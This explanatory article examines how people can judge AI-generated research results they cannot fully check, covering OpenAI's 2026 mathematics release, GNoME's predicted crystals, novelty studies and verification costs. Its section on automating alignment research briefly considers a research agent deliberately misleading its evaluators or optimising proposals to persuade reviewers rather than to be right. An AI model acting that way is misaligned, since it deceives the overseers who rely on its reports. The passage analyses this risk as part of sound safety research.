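# Recognizing valuable results in AI-generated research that humans cannot fully understand

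## Automated research and the question of what its output is worth

Automated research is scientific or mathematical work that an AI system carries out largely by itself. Older software helped researchers with single tasks, such as fitting a curve or searching a database. In the last few years, developers have used large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text, like the ones behind ChatGPT) to build systems that attempt the whole job, from picking a question to writing the paper. These systems now produce results faster than specialists can read them. Some of the results rest on arguments that no specialist has followed from end to end, but someone still has to decide which results to believe and build on.

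Automated research is older than language models. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) traces it to the "Robot Scientist" of 2004, a laboratory system that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, ran the experiments and interpreted the results. According to the paper, its successor, Adam, became the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own, in 2009. These systems logged their hypotheses and where they came from, so an outsider could audit each claim. Language-model systems can work on far more subjects, but the paper argues that they lack the same auditability.

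### What a research agent does

A research agent is an AI system that proposes ideas, carries out the work and reports results with little human direction. (Ding and colleagues draw the line more loosely: for them a system qualifies if it runs even one stage of research and picks its own next action within that stage.)

Suppose a bird charity wants a program that identifies the species in a photograph, but its volunteers have mislabeled about one in ten of the photographs the program will learn from. The charity gives an AI research agent some computing time and asks it to find a better way of learning from bad labels. The agent searches published papers and decides to try skipping, early in training, the photographs where the program's guess and the label disagree most. It writes the code, trains the program with and without this change, and tests both versions on photographs that neither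 was trained on. The error rate is 12% without the change and 10% with it. The agent then writes an eight-page paper with a graph, an introduction and a list of references, all without a human picking the idea or looking at the code.

Those eight pages could look exactly like good research and be worth nothing. Ding and colleagues name several ways this happens, all of which could apply to the bird example. The agent may have used a weak baseline, setting up the ordinary version so badly that almost anything would beat it. A second run with different random numbers might show no gain. The paper might cite another paper that does not exist. Or the agent may have tried forty tricks and written up only the one that came out ahead by luck.

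To rule these out, a reader needs the code, the random seeds and a log of everything the agent tried. Ding and colleagues examined 24 working systems to see how many developers supply such materials. Developers had released code for 83% of the systems, but they had released the seeds or traces needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. They had described any method of checking that a result was new for only 38% as well. The sample is small and consists mostly of systems that do research on AI itself. The novelty figure is also less reliable than the release figures, because a second person coding the same papers agreed less often on novelty checks than on what the developers had released.

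### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and two ways of checking

A task is crisp if it has clear criteria for success on which experts reliably agree. Cutting the error rate on a fixed set of unseen photographs is one example. Crisp tasks can also be very hard. The research group Epoch AI keeps a collection of unsolved mathematical problems, each with a program that checks proposed answers. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that this works when a problem asks for an object rather than an argument. For example, an equation may have no known whole-number solution, and trying every candidate may be hopeless, but anyone can plug in one candidate and see whether it works. Epoch AI also allows some checking programs that give strong numerical evidence short of a proof.

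A fuzzy task has no clear criteria of success, and competent experts may disagree about whether someone has done it well. Whether the bird trick deserves a month of another group's time is a fuzzy question. So are many questions in AI safety research, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. For example, a research agent might argue that a certain way of training will stop future, more capable models from deceiving the people who run them. Nobody can test that on models that don't exist yet, and two good researchers may reach opposite conclusions about the argument. A single field can contain both crisp and fuzzy questions. Mathematicians have very clear criteria for whether a proof is valid, but they may disagree about whether the theorem was worth proving.

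Researchers have long relied on peer review for both kinds of judgment. The editor of a journal or conference sends a manuscript to a few specialists, usually unpaid, who recommend acceptance, changes or rejection. They consider whether the work is sound, new and interesting, but they seldom repeat the experiments or rework every line of a proof. Their time is also getting scarcer as journal submissions grow.

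A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program with the much narrower job of checking proofs written in a formal language. A person or an AI system writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof as code, and the program's small core, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. People still have to decide whether the code expresses the question they meant to ask.

### The release of October 2026

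The clearest case of automated research at scale comes from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, which published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, finding the solutions took about $2,000 of model use at the company's list prices. People then used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and afterwards the model wrote a Lean version of each argument.

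OpenAI began training a new internal model on August 28. By September 21, according to the company's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing open problems. On October 6, OpenAI posted hundreds more of the model's results on GitHub all at once.

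OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a partial catalogue, includes a proof that five colors are not enough to color the plane if no two points exactly one unit apart may share a color. It also lists a faster method for multiplying large tables of numbers. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026), OpenAI counts 63% of the problems as fully solved, with special cases solved for another 27%.

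Very little human work went into each result. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI maths release* that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT's Pro tier, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost between $100 and $1,000. The model did less than the bird charity's agent in one respect, because OpenAI supplied the problems.

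It is unclear how many of the manuscripts Lean has checked. OpenAI's official announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, refers to Lean versions of "many" of the proofs but gives no totals for manuscripts, problems or Lean checks. The available figures come from people describing the GitHub repository, and they differ. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026), a fierce attack on the release by two computer scientists, puts the number of Lean-checked papers at 162. *‘Pure insanity’* (Signal Desk, 2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge, reports that OpenAI counts 300 of 719 manuscripts as having their main results checked (there were originally 722, but OpenAI withdrew three). The smaller figure probably counts problems and the larger one manuscripts, since 162 of the 372 problems is 44%, close to the 42% that 300 of 719 gives. Either way, more than half of the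 release had no machine check in the first week. OpenAI conceded in the repository's notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

On October 7, less than a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had broken the argument in one of them, and the other two depended on a construction from it. By October 10, Leech and colleagues had counted fourteen more proofs that had needed repairs. They regard that as normal for mathematics at the frontier, while DeMillo and Lipton see the same corrections as evidence of a fragile and buggy production line. These counts came too early to support either view. After four days, people had found faults in 17 of the 722 manuscripts, a little over 2%, but hardly anyone could have read more than a handful by then. The true share of faulty manuscripts could be much higher.

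### From output to accepted advance

In 1979 DeMillo, Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which other people read the proof, criticize it, generalize it and absorb it into their own work. DeMillo and Lipton now apply this argument to OpenAI's release, writing that posting a result is different from submitting it to that process. They also make the much stronger claim that a machine proof nobody can read is not a proof, which many mathematicians would reject. The weaker point is hard to dispute. Before an AI-generated result becomes an accepted advance, a person or system has to produce and report it, and other people then have to notice it, check it, judge it important and use it. A valuable result can be lost, or a worthless one accepted, at any of these steps.

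Valuable results can be lost as early as the production stage. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems, and the company published nothing from about 3,600 of them. A failed attempt may still contain half an idea that a specialist would have recognized, but outsiders cannot check because OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for just ten results. A week earlier, an independent advisory group of mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study had asked AI companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. Leech and colleagues found prompts for only the same ten results. Worthless results also enter at this stage, when the agent picks which attempt to write up, as with the lucky trick out of forty in the bird example.

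Readers can miss a sound result if the report is badly written. OpenAI has promised better citations and exposition in future releases, which suggests that it was not satisfied with these manuscripts. A person edited one of them, about the Riemann zeta function, to make it more readable, but this was an exception to the standard procedure. Conversely, a paper can be fluent and well organized but have no substance. Good writing used to be weak evidence that an author had worked carefully, and it is weaker evidence now that language models can write fluently about anything.

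Whether a result gets noticed is partly luck. More than three dozen mathematicians gave The Verge their reactions to the release, in words like "overwhelming" and "surreal". Nobody was going to read all of it, so people made lists. *OpenAI Math Collection* arranges 188 of the papers, mostly from theoretical computer science and combinatorics, into 103 groups. A useful lemma on page 40 of an obscure manuscript may go unread, while a manuscript that is on such a list or has a famous conjecture in its title will find readers quickly, whether or not it is right.

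Most of the expert labor goes into checking, and good results are probably lost there most often because nobody qualified has a month free to check them. A small error can also sink a good result. The fourteen repaired proofs survived because someone fixed them, but a busy reader who found the error first might well have abandoned the paper. A bad result can get past a referee who skims, or past Lean if the formal statement differs from the question mathematicians were asking. As of October 10, Leech and colleagues knew of nobody who had confirmed that the statements in the release matched the originals.

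Judging importance was easier than usual in this case because mathematicians had already singled out many of the problems as worth solving. Leech and colleagues note that 90 of them appear on a list of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, although AI systems drew up that ranking. When a research agent picks its own questions, readers have no such prior judgment to rely on. A concept that nobody asked for may look like a curiosity for years, and a trivial idea restated in grand language may impress a reader from a neighboring field. DeMillo and Lipton put the burden of showing significance entirely on whoever produces a result, which would save readers a great deal of time but would also discard any important result that its producer could not explain.

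Results are often used early, although use is supposed to come last. One wrong sign led to the withdrawal of all three manuscripts, because two of them had built on the faulty construction in the third before anyone outside OpenAI could look at it. A correct result can also go unused because nobody knows what to do with it. DeMillo and Lipton think a manuscript has practically no use if a graduate student cannot learn a new way of thinking from it. That seems too strong for an algorithm, which an engineer can run without understanding its proof. It is more plausible for a theorem whose main value would have been its method.

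The people responsible for research agents, and the editors and funders who receive the output, have limited expert time. They can check a few results thoroughly. For most of the others, they will have a manuscript they only partly understand, perhaps a machine check, perhaps some evidence that the method works, and the opinions of people or AI systems that have looked at it briefly. How can they tell from this evidence which results are real advances?

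## Correct, new, important and understood are four separate judgements

People who call a result a real advance usually mean that it is correct, new and important, and that somebody understands it. In mathematics, these four properties used to occur together, because anyone who solved a famous problem had almost always needed a new idea and could explain it afterwards. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis, a former research mathematician, likens solving a big conjecture to a cryptographic proof that the solver had invented a new concept. Bessis thinks this no longer holds, because an AI system can produce a solution without any concept that a reader can identify. The four judgements therefore need separate definitions.

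A result is correct if what it states is true. For a theorem, this means the statement follows from the accepted axioms. For the bird charity's trick, it means skipping the suspicious photographs lowers the error rate and would do so again on fresh photographs. A result is new if nobody has reported it before, in any wording or notation. It is important if knowing it would change what other people do, such as which problems they work on or what they can build. It is understood if at least one person can explain the idea behind it and use that idea elsewhere.

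People can understand the same mathematical idea in different ways. In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the geometer William Thurston lists seven ways to think about the derivative of a function, including as a slope, as a speed and as what you see under a very strong microscope. A student can know one of these and miss the others. What readers understand about a theorem also depends on which proof they read. *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* (Lehalle, 2026) gives the example of Pythagoras's theorem, which can be proved by cutting up areas or by comparing similar triangles. Readers learn different things from the two proofs.

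### Results that pass some tests and fail others

Whole numbers that end in 7 and are divisible by 9 are spaced exactly 90 apart (27, 117, 207 and so on). This theorem is correct, a schoolchild can understand the proof, and quite possibly nobody has written it down before, but it is unimportant. A computer could print thousands of similar theorems by changing the digits, and a proof assistant would accept every one. Thurston describes people who are new to computers printing out the first 10,000 prime numbers, then realizing they didn't want the list.

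The difficulty of a proof is a poor measure of a theorem's importance. Bessis calls his own second-best theorem "shockingly easy to prove" once the right definitions were in place, so a ranking by proof difficulty would have put his paper near the bottom. The hard part was guessing that something like the theorem should exist and finding the concepts to express it. Other mathematicians later adopted his definitions, which appeared in a 700-page book.

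A result can also be understood, new and important without being correct. Thurston cites Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts quickly came to believe because of its main ideas, long before anyone could check the details. Checking then revealed a serious gap, and the proof that experts had understood did not work until Wiles closed the gap about a year later with Richard Taylor's help.

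The four-color theorem is a correct result that people found hard to understand. It states that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring countries have different colors. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by having a computer work through a huge number of cases. Many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof. Thurston thought few of them doubted the theorem and most just wanted to know why it was true. Mathematicians did understand the proof's strategy, so this is a milder case than a machine proof that nobody can follow at all.

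### Work that looks new

A fluent paraphrase can make old work look original. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 specialists in language processing to assume that 50 AI-generated research documents were plagiarized and to look for the sources. The documents were 36 proposals generated for the study with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four proposals from an earlier study and ten papers by a research agent called The AI Scientist. The specialists scored a document 5 if its method matched one or two earlier papers point for point, and 4 if a large part of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the earlier papers' authors to see whether they agreed.

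The original authors confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents (24%). The share rises to 36% if cases where the authors could not be reached are included. The specialists judged only two documents completely original. All the documents with a score of 5 had already passed an automated check, in which a language model searched an academic database and compared each proposal with the closest papers it found. This check rejected only about 1% of proposals in the system Gupta and Pruthi used to generate them.

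The earlier study, by Chenglei Si and colleagues, found that experts rated AI-generated proposals as more novel than human ones, but those experts were not told to look for copying. When Gupta and Pruthi's specialists did look, they gave scores of 4 or 5 to two of the four proposals that Si's team had published as examples. An expert's impression of novelty is therefore weak evidence unless the expert has searched for a source. Gupta and Pruthi's study cannot show that AI systems copy more than people do, because nobody searched human proposals in the same way. It also used a model from 2024. The proposals had no results yet, but testing them would not reveal copying, since a copied method may work as well as the original did.

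Mathematicians have the same worry about proofs. Universiteit Leiden's *Leiden Declaration* (2026), by an international group of researchers, raises the question of how to tell a new AI proof from a clever reworking of existing work.

### GNoME and the predicted crystals

In November 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that their AI system GNoME had found 2.2 million promising crystal structures. They listed 384,870 of these as stable and called the result "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity".

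Here, a crystal is called "stable" if a calculation predicts that it will not break down into other compounds. A program estimates the energy of the proposed arrangement of atoms and compares it with the energies of other compounds, or mixtures of compounds, that contain the same elements in the same proportions. The crystal counts as stable if none of them has a lower energy. The calculation assumes a temperature of absolute zero.

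Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, checked the list for compounds that were credible, novel and useful. A compound was credible if someone could make the predicted crystal, novel if it was more than a trivial extension of a known compound, and useful if there was some evidence that it could do something. These conditions are close to correct, new and important.

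Many entries failed on credibility because they put nearly identical metals on separate sites in the crystal. One compound, for example, has terbium atoms on one set of sites and samarium atoms on another. The two have the same charge and almost the same size, so at the temperatures where chemists make such compounds they would almost certainly mix at random, giving a disordered version of a known structure. The calculation leaves this out because it applies at absolute zero, and heat favors disorder.

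To test whether the entries were new, the two chemists drew ten at random from the 384,870 and looked for each structure in the main catalogue of known inorganic crystals. They found a counterpart for all ten. Ten is a small sample, but if fewer than three-quarters of all the entries had counterparts, the chance of finding one for all ten would be less than 6%. The bigger uncertainty is what counts as a counterpart, which the chemists decided themselves.

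Usefulness was the weakest point. More than 18,000 entries contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements that are available only in minute amounts. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium. Nobody had demonstrated a function for any of the listed compounds, so Cheetham and Seshadri refused to call them materials. They still considered the approach sound and expected the list to contain some novel compounds. Silicon Republic reported that DeepMind stood by "all claims" in its paper.

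Later work suggests that both sides were partly right about novelty. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) compares 5,000 GNoME entries with 81,531 formulas catalogued since 1980. Only 3.6% of the entries use a set of elements that appears in the catalogue, but 76.8% combine their elements in familiar proportions. Most entries are therefore new if a new combination of elements is enough, but far fewer are if the proportions must also be new. DeepMind chose which entries to release, so these percentages may not hold for the whole list. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) supports the concern about disorder. It examines 45,195 four-element GNoME structures that contain at least three metals and that a model had judged possible to make. In 86% of them, at least two of the metals are similar enough in size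 that they might mix.

Laboratory tests ran into the same problems. Alongside the GNoME paper, a team with a robotic laboratory called A-Lab reported making 41 new compounds from 58 targets. The targets came from another database, and the team had cross-checked them against DeepMind's. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) recount in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* that Leeman and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds was new and most were probably known disordered compounds. The A-Lab team later corrected its count to 36 of 57. It explained that "new" had meant new to its prediction software, and that it had counted partly disordered versions as successes.

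Di Gianluca and colleagues then tried to make 34 predicted compounds by melting the ingredients together with an electric arc. Three attempts produced new compounds with an ordered structure that at least one database had predicted. A fourth produced an ordered structure that nobody had reported, but it wasn't the predicted one. Ten produced disordered structures related to the predicted ones. Two others produced the predicted compounds, so the predictions were correct, but the compounds weren't new. The researchers learned this only from a later, more thorough literature search. One of the two, a compound of yttrium, tin and copper, was already in the catalogue of known crystals, but the database of predictions had labeled it "theoretical".

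The low success rate does not carry over directly to GNoME, because the 34 targets came from three other databases, and a compound that fails to form in one kind of furnace may form in another. Predictions can also succeed much more often. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite an earlier group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds within a single chemical family that chemists already understood well. Predictions seem to deserve more trust in well-studied areas, where discoveries are also less likely to be surprising.

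### Can a result have value if nobody understands it?

With GNoME the dispute was mostly over whether the results were correct, new and useful. Some mathematicians now argue that a machine proof could pass all three of those tests and still be worthless because nobody understands it. Their argument has three premises:

1. The purpose of mathematical research is human understanding.
2. A result has value only to the extent that it serves this purpose.
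3. A result that nobody understands does nothing for anyone's understanding.

People usually cite Thurston for the first premise. In his essay he measured success by whether mathematicians' work helps people think more clearly about mathematics, and in 2010 he wrote online that "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people often quote him without the context. He was defending his work after Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had used it as an example of speculation running ahead of proof. In *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, they replied that he had steered the discussion away from whether readers can rely on the published record.

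The first premise has many supporters. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published in September 2026, presents a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for reaching understanding, and they worry that AI companies are using it in a way that undermines understanding. According to *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026), AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems a week earlier. More than 7,200 people signed the declaration within five days.

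Another Fields medalist, Gowers, declined to sign because he does not fully accept the first premise. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems. He doesn't want to tell people at the problem-solving end, or himself, that their temperament is wrong. If he is right, the first premise describes what many mathematicians want from their work, but it can't determine what a theorem is worth to everyone.

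DeMillo and Lipton defend the other two premises most directly. They doubt that the formal statement is right and that the proof checker is flawless, but they grant both for the sake of argument and ask what use the proof is. In their view, a proof is useful because people absorb its techniques and adapt them to other problems. They argue that a proof nobody can read gives people one bit of information, whether it was verified, and they compare this to learning the trillionth digit of pi.

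Neither Thurston nor the 25 medalists went that far. Thurston accepted that people want proven theorems they can apply, but added that this was "only one part of the story". The medalists write that AI-conceived ideas would never become "fully alive" unless mathematicians develop them. That is compatible with such ideas having some value before then.

One bit can be very valuable, which weakens the one-bit argument. Mathematicians already build on theorems whose proofs they haven't read, and Thurston describes learning as a graduate student that this was normal. Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, makes a similar point in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), citing the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans thousands of pages and is too long for any one person to absorb fully. But different specialists understood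 different parts of that proof. An unreadable machine proof may have no such specialists, so anyone who builds on it has to trust the checker instead.

In reply to the point about building on theorems, DeMillo and Lipton say that mathematicians often prove results of the form "if this conjecture is true, then so is that statement", and that such a result stands whether or not the conjecture is true. They are right, but the one bit, whether the conjecture is true, still matters. If it is true, everyone can use the statement without the "if", whereas if it is false, the result no longer gives any reason to believe the statement.

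Knowing the answer can also direct effort. Once someone has refuted a conjecture, others can stop trying to prove it. But a correct result can also lead people to abandon a subject that still needs work, and they could end up understanding less of it than they would have without the result. Early in his career Thurston proved a string of dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the subject because he was "cleaning it out". He thought that plenty of good questions remained, and that people left because the papers were too hard for newcomers to learn from and little credit seemed to be left for anyone else. This is one man's recollection, and he did understand his own theorems, but it gives some support to the medalists' fear that mass-produced answers "could destroy fertile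 ground".

The second premise looks weakest when someone has a practical decision to make. Suppose a proof shows that no delivery schedule could beat a trucking company's current one by more than 1%. The company can stop paying to look for a better schedule, and it saves the same amount whether or not anyone can follow the proof. Nguyen compares this to using GPS without any expertise in navigation. The comparison is imperfect, because engineers understand GPS and can fix it when it fails, but it does show that people can use something without understanding it themselves.

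People may come to understand a result later. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret machine proofs, as they already do with difficult human ones. Lehalle gives the example of *The Nine Chapters on the Mathematical Art*, a Chinese collection of mathematical recipes about 2,000 years old. Scholars dismissed it as incorrect mathematics for centuries, until research between 1960 and 1980 showed that the recipes were advanced algorithms. But the people who devised the recipes presumably knew why they worked, so the example is stronger evidence that readers can recover lost understanding than that they can understand something nobody ever has.

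Somebody also has to want to interpret the result. Bessis announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk, and never wrote out the proof. He hoped a younger mathematician would write it, but now thinks that claiming the result removed the incentive. Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher who wrote the other response to the declaration, points out that universities judge mathematicians largely by counting their papers and citations. A mathematician who spends a year working out why a machine's proof succeeds may have little to show a hiring committee, since the theorem was already proved.

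## When checking a result costs more than producing it

Many plans for automated research rely on the claim that evaluating work is easier than generating it. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes trial and error, but anyone can check the answer, 83 × 97, with a single multiplication. In computer science, NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check efficiently. The number of checking steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, even if finding the evidence means searching through exponentially many candidates.

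The analogy to NP works for tasks where someone can write the checking program in advance, such as Epoch AI's equations. It works less well for claims that something doesn't exist. Problems in NP are guaranteed to have quickly checkable evidence only when the answer is "yes", so if an equation has no solution, there may be no short proof to check. Safety claims usually have this form. A training method is safe if there is no situation in which it leads to serious harm, so one failure would refute the claim even after a thousand successful tests.

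Proofs written for people can also be hard to check. Unlike the formal proofs that Lean checks, they leave out steps that the author expects readers to fill in, and filling in one of those steps can be as hard as proving the theorem. For fuzzy tasks, there is no agreed way to check a result.

Checking a result can cost more than producing it, even when checking takes less effort. Comparing the effort involved treats the two as jobs the same person might do, but with a research agent, a machine produces the result and a human expert does most of the checking. A mathematician might need a month to find a certain proof and two days to check it. If a model can write the proof for $12, the mathematician's two days are by far the larger expense. The verification cost of a result is the expert time and other resources needed to establish whether the result holds. A field has a verification bottleneck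 when checking results, rather than producing them, limits how much of its research becomes reliable knowledge.

### Recognizing good work that one could not have done

In 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed building AI systems that could do alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue what people intend) as well as the best human experts. He distinguished two versions of the claim that evaluating alignment proposals is easier than generating them. In the strong version, people can tell all good proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. In the weak version, people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them.

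Leike thinks the strong version is probably false. If it were true, developers could get a good automated researcher simply by training a model on human ratings of its proposals. He is fairly optimistic about the weak version, but it is less reassuring than it seems, since someone can be better at evaluating than at generating and still be bad at both. Accepting bad proposals is also worse than missing good ones. A reviewer who rejects a good proposal can use some more computing time to get another, but a bad proposal could do great harm if a developer relies on it.

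Wentworth objects in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) that evaluators may not know enough to judge the research. He cites a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink. The expert can't make the client understand why this is impossible. Wentworth expects people who hand alignment research to an AI system to be in the client's position.

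In Wentworth's main example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. A colleague inspects the model's internals and finds no attempt to deceive, so their boss trusts the answer. But the model was only predicting what text usually follows such a question, and its answer had nothing to do with the plan's results. Because nobody notices the failure, nobody can learn from it and try again. Wentworth proposes that whoever commissions the work learn the subject, and he expects even partial knowledge to help.

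A reviewer of the essay replied that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, so people can get some value from experts who know more than they do. If this were mostly false, the reviewer argued, someone who solved alignment could not convince anyone else. That is a good reason not to give up on evaluation, but the people who recognize a sound new idea usually have years of experience in the subject, and Wentworth's client does not. Both sides could be right if evaluating an idea is easier than generating one for people who know the field, but nearly impossible for people who don't.

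An AI system may also be much better at persuading reviewers than at being right. Suppose a million possible proposals would convince a reviewer, but only a hundred of them would work. If a research agent searched only for proposals that convince the reviewer, about one in 10,000 of those it found would work. People could write any of the same proposals, but theirs presumably work far more often because most people are trying to be right. A reviewer therefore needs to know how a proposal was produced as well as what it contains.

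Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes output-focused from process-focused evaluation. A reader assessing the accuracy of a string theory textbook can try to follow the physics (output) or check the peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it (process). Most judgments mix the two. A detective might believe Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob seems unlikely to be able to invent such a story. If Bob were superintelligent, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence.

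Carlsmith thinks evidence about the process may be harder to get for AI systems. People often have good reason to believe that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good research, but they may have no such reason for a research agent. Developers can get some evidence from tasks they can grade. For example, they can train a system on physics problems of difficulty 1, see how it does at difficulty 2, and guess from the result how it would do at difficulty 3, where they can't grade the answers. This doesn't work if the system is deliberately misleading them.

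How much this matters depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith is most hopeful about research that aims to raise a measured number, or where experiments and mathematics can settle disputes, and he puts a lot of alignment research in this group. He worries more about conceptual research, where people can judge an argument only by thinking about it and often disagree. A commenter replying to *Can we safely automate alignment research?* on the forum LessWrong argues that developers can ultimately check AI capabilities work against things like revenue, but have only fallible human judgment for alignment. That claim seems too strong for the experimental part of alignment research, but about right for arguments about systems that don't exist yet.

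### What it takes to check ten lemmas

Mathematics should be well suited to human evaluation, because experts agree on what a valid proof is. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians ran a trial that shows how much work the checking still takes. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) contains ten questions from their own research, most of them lemmas (smaller results that help to prove a larger theorem). They had already proved each answer in about five pages or less, but had kept the proofs off the internet. Anyone could try the questions for about a week before the answers came out. Human experts had to judge the attempts, because a question can have several correct proofs.

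*As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) reports that five of the proofs from OpenAI's model appeared to be correct. Google DeepMind's research agent, Aletheia, appeared to get six right, but experts disagreed about whether one of them was valid. DeepMind released no Aletheia solution for the other four problems (*RMA*, 2026), so the disputed proof was one of only six. The proofs were short, and the person who set each question already had a correct proof.

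The mathematician Daniel Litt told Howlett that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". They would overstate a published result they cited, or make a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. Abouzaid said some of the mistakes were ones no human who knew the terminology would make. A referee's experience of where people go wrong is less useful for catching errors like these.

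Referees also need to know a field's unwritten conventions. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) examines two Aletheia proofs for the seventh question, one valid and one with a well-hidden fatal error. Specialists assume that certain groups in that question are "linear", though not all such groups are. A checker who didn't know this convention could easily reject a proof for relying on it and miss the real error. To test whether an AI checker could find the real error, the researchers added the convention to the text and removed a second argument that depended on the faulty one.

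*RMA* regraded the first-round answers with at least three experts per problem. Experts could decline problems outside their specialty, and they could label a proof "inconclusive" if it had a gap that might be repairable. Much of the work of verification probably goes into inconclusive proofs, where a referee can neither accept the proof nor point to a definite mistake.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on ten new problems in late May and early June. Thirty referees then met at Harvard for two days to grade 39 anonymous answers, with two or three referees on each. If all thirty worked both days, each answer took about a day and a half of expert time. At an assumed $500 per expert-day, checking one answer cost about $770, not counting the editors' time. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced its ten answers for $117, or about $12 each,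 so checking an answer cost roughly 65 times as much as producing it.

*ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a more elaborate system that calls several AI models and cost about $350 per problem. This higher production cost narrowed the gap between producing an answer and checking it, but checking still cost more at the assumed rate. On the nine problems that both systems answered, ProofCouncil solved six and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved four.

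Referees found many of the answers hard to check because they often explained routine steps in meticulous detail but said only that the hardest step followed from "standard arguments". Some answers cited papers that did not contain the results attributed to them. One proof relied on a false lemma, presented as a consequence of published work, to which the referees constructed a counterexample.

Producing answers has become cheaper still. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports on a later round in which GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, passed seven of ten problems for a total of $36, or less than $4 for each of the ten. The organizers still needed thirty experts. The problems and the pass mark differed between rounds, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of progress.

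The length of an answer is a poor guide to how long it will take to check. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) point out in *Managing Verification Debt* that a short remark can introduce an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may be easy to assess. They use "verification debt" to mean the checking still to be done when people build on a result before examining it. The two OpenAI manuscripts that relied on a third with a sign error are an example.

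### How cheaper production could reduce verified knowledge

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that the effort of writing a paper used to keep a lot of unreliable work from reaching journal referees. AI has weakened this filter without making papers much easier to check. Ma thinks validity (whether the evidence and reasoning support the claims) takes the most work to check, since readers can often form a first impression of novelty and importance from the abstract. Gupta and Pruthi's study is a reason to distrust that first impression of novelty.

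In *The Verification Bottleneck*, Achim (2026) builds a mathematical model of what happens to peer review when research becomes easier to produce. Each researcher in the model knows roughly how good their project is, but the journal's editor can see only its scope. Scope is any visible feature that takes effort to produce and could make the project more valuable. For the bird charity's trick, it could be the number of photograph collections the researcher tested the trick on.

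The editor announces in advance how deeply reviewers will check projects of each scope. Researchers want deeper checking because it establishes more scientific value, but it takes more reviewer time, as broader projects generally do. Reviewers volunteer their time and offer more hours when they expect each hour to establish more value.

Scope helps the editor as long as weaker researchers find it too expensive to imitate stronger ones. Let *v* be the value that a weak researcher gets from review and *c* the cost of producing the project. The weak researcher will stay with a small project if

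*v*(large) − *v*(small) ≤ *c*(large) − *c*(small).

Suppose a large project costs the weak researcher $5,000 more to produce than a small one, and the deeper review it receives is worth $3,000 more to them. The weak researcher would lose $2,000 by imitating the strong one, so they submit a small project. If AI cuts the extra cost to $500, the weak researcher gains $2,500 by imitating, and the editor can no longer tell the two apart by project size.

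The editor could demand more scope, but reviewers would then have to check all the extra material. If cost rises in proportion to scope, the gap between the large and small projects has to be about six times as wide to remove the incentive to imitate. Achim proves that keeping a fixed gap in the value of review eventually takes more reviewer time than any fixed budget allows.

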